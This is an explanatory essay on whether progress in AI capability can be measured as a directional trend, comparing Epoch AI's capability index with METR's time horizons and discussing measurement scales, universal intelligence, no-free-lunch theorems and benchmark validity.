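# Whether Progress in AI Capability and Safety Is a Measurable Directional Trend

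## What the claim that AI is progressing asserts

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that newer AI systems do better than older ones. The evidence is mostly test scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A typical benchmark might contain five hundred programming problems, with solutions that a computer marks right or wrong. Most people care about the scores as evidence of a *construct*, the property that the test's designers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning ability or skill at software engineering. Charts of progress usually show only the *frontier*, the systems with the best measured result at a given date.

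Measuring AI progress has run into some difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its latest round of results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on the skills that matter for AI research, and its full title also describes them as "getting harder to measure".

### Two measures of the same three systems

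METR also publishes one of the best-known charts of the frontier. It plots each system's *time horizon*, the length of task the system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a system can run unattended. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number per system, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

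Epoch AI and METR have both measured OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Epoch AI puts them at 125.8, 150.0 and 155.6 on the ECI. METR's horizons for them are 3.5 minutes, 3 hours 34 minutes and 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Gain | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (877 days) | GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 (182 days) | Later gain ÷ earlier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 24.2 | 5.6 | 0.23 |
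| Horizon, in minutes added | 210.5 | 505 | 2.4 |
| Horizon, in doublings | 5.9 | 1.7 | 0.29 |

Both series rank the three systems in the same order, so the frontier moved up on both, but they differ on when most of the movement happened. On the ECI, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is less than a quarter the size of the step before it, while in minutes of human work it is more than twice the size. Per day, ECI points accrued about 1.1 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, and minutes of horizon accrued between eleven and twelve times as fast. Progress therefore looks roughly steady on the first series and sharply accelerating on the second.

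The bottom row of the table suggests why. When the horizon is counted in doublings, the later step is about three tenths the size of the earlier one, close to the ECI's proportion, even though METR's measurements are unchanged. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

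The horizon figures are less precise than they look. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, while the Opus 4.6 figure dates from after 3 March, when METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, according to a follow-up note from METR (2026). If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be about 171 minutes. That would make the increase from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 even larger, so the correction does not reconcile the two series.

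The choice of tasks matters more. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, which makes the two steps roughly equal. To match the ECI's proportions, its horizon would have to be near 4 hours 20 minutes, which is much lower even for estimates whose error is often a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI's figures are also uncertain, and its intervals for GPT-5 (147.3 to 156.3) and Opus 4.6 (152.3 to 163.1) overlap. The "more than twice" figure is therefore imprecise, but the mismatch between the series is probably real. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

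### Four things the claim can mean

Someone who points to either chart and says that AI is progressing may mean only that *scores change*, meaning that newer systems get more answers right. This is a claim about performance on a test, so it requires the test to stay the same. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, although neither system had changed.

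A stronger version of the claim is that later systems rank higher on the construct itself, so that GPT-5 is a better programmer than GPT-4 and its higher score is not just the result of an easier test. This requires the score and the construct to rise together, at least roughly, but not with every release. Epoch AI scores the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 121.7, four points below the March version. Two measures can also rank similar systems in opposite orders. The ECI puts GPT-5 slightly above Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later (150.0 against 149.6), but METR's January table gives Opus 4.5 the longer horizon, 320 minutes against 214. The error bars overlap in all these cases, so none of them is strong evidence of a real difference. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are far apart on both measures, so this doubt does not apply to them.

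Most public argument, however, is about *how much* higher the later systems are, because claims about speed and acceleration depend on the size of the gains. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

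In November 2026, after eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Spanish-language news site Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), describes this as making in one year the progress that used to take two. That description is true of the models' capability, and not just their index scores, only if a point near the top of the index represents as much capability as a point near the bottom. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain.

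Last, the speaker may mean that the change is an *improvement*. This is the most ambitious of the four claims, and it introduces a standard of value rather than simply adding precision. Someone can judge one flat better than another without knowing how much better, or measure a change exactly and still think it is for the worse.

### Which numbers can carry which claim

The usual vocabulary for the problem of amounts comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In 1946 he sorted scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information those numbers carry.

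| Scale | What the numbers convey | Rewriting that keeps it intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | players' shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | order as well | any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals |
| Interval | relative size of differences as well | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | ratios of amounts as well | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | temperature in kelvins, duration |

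On the Mohs scale, a mineral ranks above another if it can scratch the other. If the numbers 1 to 10 were replaced by their squares, they would still predict every scratch test correctly, but the gaps between neighbouring numbers would increase along the scale instead of being equal. The size of a gap on such a scale is therefore not a property of the minerals.

Celsius temperatures have meaningful differences but not meaningful ratios. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because Celsius sets its zero at the freezing point of water for convenience. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the first is no longer twice the second. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. On that scale, 20 °C is 293.15 K and 10 °C is 283.15 K, so 20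 °C is about 3.5% hotter.

A more formal version of the idea treats measurement as a mapping from a relation among things to a relation among numbers. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies it to AI systems. Here *A* ≽ *B* means that system *A* is at least as capable as system *B*. A scale *f* is at least ordinal if *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B*) exactly when *A* ≽ *B*. Any strictly increasing function of *f*, including its logarithm, also meets this condition. An interval scale also requires an empirical way to establish that the gap between *A* and *B* equals the gap between *C* and *D*.

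Converting minutes to doublings in the first table uses such a logarithm, which preserves order but does not have the form *ax* + *b*. If capability can only be ranked, both units are legitimate, and the question of whether progress sped up after GPT-5 has no answer until someone picks one. If the differences between levels of capability also have definite sizes, minutes and doublings cannot both measure those differences correctly.

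Minutes are on a ratio scale, but a system with a two-hour horizon need not be twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that a jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is tenfold. Ratios of ECI scores have no meaning, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes its zero point arbitrary. Saying that "GPT-5 is 19% more capable than GPT-4" is therefore the same kind of mistake as saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

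### Better by whose standard

Even a perfect ratio scale would not show whether more of what it measures is better. The philosopher John Searle's distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative features, from *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), is useful here. A thing has observer-independent features whatever anyone thinks of it, and observer-relative features only in relation to people who use, classify or value it. A plant's mass is observer-independent, but its status as a weed is observer-relative because it depends on somebody wanting something else to grow there.

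Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the interests of the person judging it. METR's suite contains cybersecurity tasks, and anyone can check whether a new system passes more of them than its predecessor. If it does, the change is an improvement for a company that wants its own software tested for vulnerabilities, but it may well be the opposite for people who worry about who else will use the system, even if they accept all the scores.

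Such judgements can be more than a matter of taste, as Searle recognised, because people may be able to establish a fact even if it is observer-relative. Suppose a farmer decides that every plant in a field other than wheat counts as a weed. Two inspectors can then count the weeds separately, and if their counts differ, at least one of them has miscounted, whatever plants they happen to like. Similarly, "GPT-5 is better than GPT-4" has little definite content until someone names a purpose. "GPT-5 completes longer tasks in METR's suite than GPT-4" is definite, and it is true even if a reader thinks the suite is worthless. That reader can still dispute the choice of standard by arguing that the tasks don't resemble work anybody needs done, or that another sensible selection of tasks would reverse the result.

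### Three answers

Whether capability itself is more like mass or more like weediness is where the people who study these charts part company.

Epoch AI treats AI capability as a real quantity that tests estimate. In its guide to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and calls the scale linear. In theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope indicates faster progress. This amounts to claiming that the ECI is an interval scale. But Epoch AI also says that an ECI value means nothing by itself and that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. In a separate comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5, it acknowledges that "there is no single, objective measure of long-term AI improvements".

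Lewis argues that a higher score is fair evidence that a system is more capable, but that the size of the gap between scores comes from the assumptions of whoever built the scale. He does not call "AI capability" an empty phrase, and he allows that people can sometimes rank gaps roughly, as when they judge the United States to be much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. He recommends arguing about specific questions in their own units. For example, someone who asks whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk might look at incidents or insurance premiums. On this view, GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, and one may be able to say how much the difference matters for a stated purpose, but there is no general answer to which of two steps between models was bigger.

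A more sceptical position is that "progress" mainly reflects researchers' choices about which tasks to test, what scoring they could automate and which units to plot. Perrier comes closest to this view, arguing that the procedures and scales researchers choose help to determine what they call capability. He concludes that researchers need agreed standards, and does not dismiss the measurements. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks need results a machine can mark, which tilts them towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. He does not fully adopt the sceptical position either, since he calls the capabilities he sees in real use impressive.

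METR's update of November 2026 gives sceptics some support. It added longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, so a count of useful designs would show no progress so far.

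## Defining a better system without choosing which tasks matter

A definition of "better" that did not depend on anyone's purposes would settle much of this disagreement. The simplest candidate is *dominance*. One system dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and higher on at least one.

### Dominance

Suppose three imaginary systems take tests of programming, translation and medical knowledge.

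| System | Programming | Translation | Medicine | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 50/25/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 55 | 65.0 | 66.25 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 65 | 78.3 | 82.5 |

C has the highest score on all three tests, so it has the highest average whatever the weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. B leads by 65.0 to 63.3 if the tests count equally, but A leads by 70.0 to 66.25 if programming counts for half and translation and medicine for a quarter each. As long as translation and medicine split the remainder evenly, A leads once programming's share passes about 38%. Neither choice of weights is a mistake, since a software company has good reason to prefer A and a translation agency has good reason to prefer B.

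Dominance needs only ordinal scales because it uses only the order of the systems on each test. But it gives a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 on both the ECI and METR's time horizon, so it ranks higher. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are unranked because each wins on one of the two, by margins that could be noise. Each extra test makes unranked pairs more likely. If a coin toss decided which of two systems won each test, one of them would win every test a quarter of the time with three tests, but only about once in 500 times with ten. Real scores tend to rise together, so one system wins every test more often than that.

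Some researchers accept the partial order and give up on a single number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate systems and tasks on the same 18 scales. In their simplified example, a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities should fail a task that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. But somebody still has to choose the scales. Zhou and colleagues took several of theirs from an earlier list of abilities inspired by psychology and animal cognition, and dropped those that didn't apply to language models, such as auditory processing.

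If every possible task counts, dominance cannot rank any agent above another. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, where an environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards. Suppose two agents behave differently at some point. One environment leads both of them to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to any agent that acts as the first one does, and nothing to the rest. Another environment does the same for the second agent. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment, so neither dominates. Nobody would put environments like these in a benchmark, but leaving them out means deciding which tasks matter.

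### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

A complete ranking therefore needs weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to get them from the theory of computation instead of from anyone's interests. They define the universal intelligence of an agent *π* as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
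- *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives about a millionth.

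Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people continue with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry most of the weight.

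Under this preference, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have paid off. Someone who wanted a chess opponent would reverse that order. *V* also involves an implicit choice about how to weigh early reward against late reward. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0. The first is far ahead after 100 rounds, but the second overtakes it after 640. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a discount rate by capping each environment's total reward, which leaves this trade-off to the environments.

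Other researchers have objected to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another problem is that no program can calculate *K* exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes the definition hard to turn into a usable test.

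The most damaging objection is that scores depend on the *reference machine*, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. A pattern that takes one line in one language may take fifty in another. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment, but even a few bits can change a ranking. Suppose agent P's expected rewards are 0.9 in environment X and 0.2 in environment Y, while agent Q's are 0.3 and 0.6. On a machine where X takes 3 bits and Y takes 5, these two environments add 0.119 to P's score and 0.056 to Q's. If X takes 5 bits and Y takes 3, they add 0.053 to P's and 0.084 to Q's.

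AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible universal intelligence on a given machine. Leike and Hutter proved that on some other machine the same AIXI scores close to zero, while the best possible score is close to one. That machine puts almost all the weight on an environment that permanently punishes AIXI's first move and permanently rewards any other. Similarly, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores near the top on some machine.

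Leike and Hutter describe the machines in their main constructions as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that the choice of reference machine could affect how agents rank, but they expected little difference between simple machines when the agents were highly intelligent. The proof does not refute that expectation. However, restricting the measure to natural machines would require someone to decide which machines count as natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

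### Averaging over all problems

If the set of problems is finite, one can weight all of them equally. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that under this weighting, every learning algorithm does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of somebody who eats oatmeal every morning and guesses beforehand whether it will be tasty, using only the results of previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any rule for guessing gets all three days right in one history, two right in three, one right in three and none right in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is right half the time, whether it is "expect the same as yesterday" or "expect the opposite".

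The usual reply is that the real world is not an equal mixture of all possible problems. In the oatmeal example, equal weights mean that two tasty mornings carry no information about the third, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard equal weights as an assumption that learning is impossible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption "absurd" for any real situation. For optimisation problems, Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the no-free-lunch result holds exactly when all the problems in a set are equally likely and shuffling the values within any problem always produces another problem in the set. They argue that practical classes of problem are unlikely to meet this condition.

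*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence on how much structure real problems share. At most about one in 500 random strings of bits has a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself, but real datasets compress a great deal. The paper also reports that neural networks designed for images could learn from tables of data unrelated to images, such as records of airline delays, when the tables were rearranged as pictures. A general preference for simple patterns seems to help in very different fields. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that giving simple problems more weight is also enough for some algorithms to do better than others on average.

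In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) answers that he never claimed the world was uniform. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems people give it. Knowing only that the world is not uniform does not show which algorithm matches it better, and he thinks the refutations based on simplicity just assume a particular distribution.

Both sides are partly right. Because the world is structured, we can reasonably ignore the bizarre problems on which a silly system beats a sensible one, so some general rankings are possible. But this does not help us rank A and B, because programming and translation are both highly structured, and the compressibility of real data does not show how much weight either should get.

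### Learning efficiency

Universal intelligence and the benchmark averages count results without asking how much training or built-in knowledge produced them. The AI researcher François Chollet objects that unlimited amounts of either can produce high skill at almost any task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

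skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

*Priors* are what is built into the system at the start, *experience* is its practice, and *generalisation difficulty* is how much the test differs from what the system has met before. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50,000, the faster learner is more intelligent. A ranking by efficiency can therefore be the opposite of a ranking by skill. A company that only wants the game played well may prefer a stronger program that needed a million hands.

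Chollet acknowledges that the definition needs a range of tasks. For general AI, he recommends the human range of tasks and priors like the ones people have, such as a basic grasp of objects, numbers and space. He built the first ARC-AGI benchmark around these priors. Somebody must also decide how to count the priors. A person comes to a puzzle with whatever evolution has built in and years of experience, while a language model has been trained on much of the internet. Counting only the examples in the puzzle leaves out what both started with.

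Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that claims about "human level" also depend on the tasks and on which people took the test, who are often graduate students or crowdworkers. They propose using the world's population as the reference group. They compare the resulting scale to the metre, which also began as an agreement rather than a discovery.

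People may also mean more by intelligence than efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Legg and Hutter had earlier rejected computational efficiency as part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They do give credit for learning quickly from data, which is closer to what Chollet means by efficiency.

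### Prediction loss

Language models also have a measure that needs no test questions, called *log loss*. A model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. The total loss over a text is within about two bits of the length to which the model could compress that text, so a model with a lower loss has captured more of the text's patterns.

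Legg and Hutter discuss compression as a test of intelligence. Compressing text well depends on predicting it well, which takes some knowledge of grammar, the subject and how arguments develop. The Hutter Prize originally asked entrants to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. Legg and Hutter also report the criticisms that a good compressor may not easily become a general-purpose AI, and that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world that would be little help in compressing an encyclopedia.

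Loss still depends on the choice of text, because the sample determines how much each kind of text counts. Suppose one model needs 0.9 bits per character for prose and 0.7 for computer code, while another needs 1.0 and 0.5. The first model has the lower loss on a sample that is 90% prose (0.88 against 0.95), but the second has the lower loss on an even mixture (0.75 against 0.80). A bit saved on a comma also counts as much as a bit saved on a digit in a drug dose.

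No real model can avoid this problem by predicting everything well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence it predicts badly by always choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of no more than one half. A short addition to the predictor's own program can generate this sequence, so another program can predict it perfectly, but the original predictor's loss grows without limit.

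### Progress in science

Philosophers of science have a similar problem defining what makes one theory better than another. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn suggested that science could progress from its primitive beginnings without approaching a final truth, and compared it to evolution, which has no goal. We can claim that GPT-5 improves on GPT-4 by comparing the two, but to claim that AI is getting closer to human-level intelligence, we also have to define human-level intelligence. A new definition can change how far there is left to go.

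Kuhn also noticed that new theories can lose explanations that old ones provided. Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by supposing that they all contained a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory was better in most ways, but it did not dominate the phlogiston theory, because for a long time it could not explain this resemblance.

Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), measured progress by problem-solving. His measure adds up the problems a theory solves, weighted by their importance, and subtracts the difficulties it creates. The theory doesn't have to be true. The measure is very close to a benchmark average, and it requires someone to judge how important each problem is.

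Philosophers in a different tradition measure how close theories are to the truth. In 1963 Karl Popper proposed a version of dominance in which one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false ones and no fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. Most scientific theories are probably false in some detail, so the definition is rarely useful for comparing them.

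Ilkka Niiniluoto and others replaced it with *truthlikeness*, a measure of a theory's distance from the truth. Miller showed that such distances can depend on vocabulary. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says it is cold, rainy and windy, making one mistake. Bob says it is cold, dry and still, making three. The weather can also be described by whether it is hot, whether the heat matches the rain (hot and rainy, or cold and dry) and whether the heat matches the wind (hot and windy, or cold and still). In these terms, Ann is wrong on all three points and Bob only on the first. The second vocabulary can express everything the first can, though it sounds contrived. Niiniluoto accepts that truthlikeness is relative to a question and a set of concepts, which people choose according to what they want to know.

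Alexander Bird, in "What Is Scientific Progress?" (2007), argues that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. A true belief counts only if there are good grounds for it, just as a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence of ability. Accumulation gives progress a direction without a final goal. But counting the grains of sand on a beach also adds to knowledge, and ranking a discovery in genetics as greater progress requires a judgement about which knowledge is significant.

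### Claims that mix fact and value

None of these attempts removes the need for judgement, but a claim can involve a value judgement and still be tested against evidence. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claims* for empirical claims in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. For example, researchers can test the claim "Long commutes reduce well-being" with data, but only after deciding what counts as living well. "AI systems are getting better at medical advice" is similar. Doctors can check the answers, but somebody has to decide how bad a missed heart attack is compared with an unnecessary trip to hospital.

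One response is to report only neutral facts, such as how many heart attacks each system missed, and let readers decide which system is better. That works when readers have time to combine the facts. Alexandrova resists this approach as a general policy because people want to know about well-being itself, and a definition of well-being without the values would describe something else.

"Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?" (2018) argues that mixed claims can be objective if researchers handle the values properly. Researchers should state the value judgements in their measures, check whether those judgements are controversial, and if so, consult the people affected. Otherwise, they may impose their own values on others or not notice that they have made a value judgement.

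For the three imaginary systems, this would mean publishing the weights and the reasons for them, and letting the systems' users object. The users may still disagree, since the software company and the translation agency want different things. In that case the testers can publish a ranking for each set of weights, and C comes first in all of them.

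## How benchmarks are chosen and whether they stay the same test

Publishing the weights shows how much programming counts, but someone still has to choose which problems represent programming. The test can show a trend only if its problems, scoring and conditions also stay the same while the systems change. SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming, has had difficulties with both its choice of problems and its consistency since its release in 2023.

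### The life of a benchmark

SWE-bench is meant to measure skill at software engineering. Its designers took the tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes from a resolved report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system reads the report and the unrepaired code, then writes its own repair. Using real tasks is a good choice, but these leave out other programming languages, companies' private code and all the work that happens before anyone writes a report.

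The designers also had to choose how to score repairs. Every task has hidden tests, short programs that check whether the fault is gone and whether the rest of the software still works. A repair counts only if it passes all of them, and the clarity of its code doesn't affect the score. Someone who cares whether colleagues can maintain the code would score the same repairs differently.

Machine scoring limits which problems a test can include. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, requires answers that a computer can check, often whole numbers. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues, from experience selecting competition problems, that creative problems are surprisingly hard to write in this format. Tests that require proofs avoid this limit but need human judges. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*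 describes graders at Harvard who passed AI-written proofs if the flaws were minor and easy to fix, though some answers were borderline.

Designers then discard some of what they have collected. For SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. Other designers select by difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the makers calibrated the games on human players, who can solve 100% of them. The games are meant to measure what people can do and AI systems can't yet, so low early scores are intended. But a typical player does not score 100%. The score depends on how few actions a player needs, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates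 that the average human tester scored 48%.

Dropping tasks because a current AI system can solve them biases the benchmark against that system. Suppose systems X and Y each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, including 40 that both solve. If the designers drop every task that X solves, 40 remain. X now scores zero, while Y solves 20 of the 40 and scores 50%. The filter created this entire gap, since the two systems scored the same on the full set. If X had been slightly better than Y, the filter would have reversed their order. Filtering against several systems at once spreads the disadvantage among them, but it also starts them all near zero and makes the next generation's improvement look steeper.

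Eventually the best systems get close to the highest achievable score and the test *saturates*: it can no longer distinguish between them. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of the new test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A graph that joined the two tests' scores into a single line would probably show a drop at the switch, even though no system had got worse.

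### A review of 445 benchmarks

Judgements like these are easier to challenge when designers state them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often designers do so. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. The AI model GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

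One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering what the designers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. Second reviewers answered the same questions for 46 randomly chosen papers. Agreement between the first and second reviewers averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other experts would therefore have produced somewhat different percentages.

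Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the construct their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. That leaves about 41% of benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from whatever datasets were easiest to obtain. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measures its construct.

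Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare systems. This may be the most serious gap for a claim about progress, because readers of the other papers cannot tell whether a lead of one or two points is due to luck.

Tasks chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

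The paper makes eight recommendations for benchmark design. Designers should define what they want to measure, keep unrelated skills out of the score, sample tasks that represent the whole field, and document any reuse of older datasets. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics to compare models, study models' mistakes, and argue explicitly that the test measures what they claim.

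Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. However, the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some models had seen the originals. A rising GSM8K score is therefore decent evidence of improvement at school mathematics, though it probably exaggerates the amount. It is much weaker evidence of improvement at "logical reasoning".

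The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not hold for many of the tests that AI companies quote when they launch a model.

### What would make a reasoning test valid

The standard for a good validity argument depends on what one thinks a construct is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from psychology and asks which suits language models.

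The *causal account*, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. For a reasoning benchmark, researchers would need to find whatever does the reasoning inside the models and show that it produces the scores. So far, research on the inner workings of models has mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. No current reasoning benchmark could meet this standard. Freiesleben thinks the standard is too strict, because describing models in terms of capabilities can help people predict the models' behavior, whatever mechanisms produce it.

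Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the *inferential account*, which asks whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. If a firm chose a model to fill in tax forms because it did well on a reasoning benchmark, the firm would need evidence for each step from the score to that decision. The same score might be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Freiesleben objects that this account makes validity cover a very wide range of questions, including ethical ones, and gives little help in working out what reasoning is.

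He prefers the *nomological account*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by how it is expected to relate to other things. The designers of a reasoning benchmark would set out these relations before writing any questions. In one established theory of human abilities, reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, but reasoning should be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. The designers would build a test for each narrow task, combine the results, and check whether the scores of many models show the expected pattern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts checks of this kind to 56 existing benchmarks.

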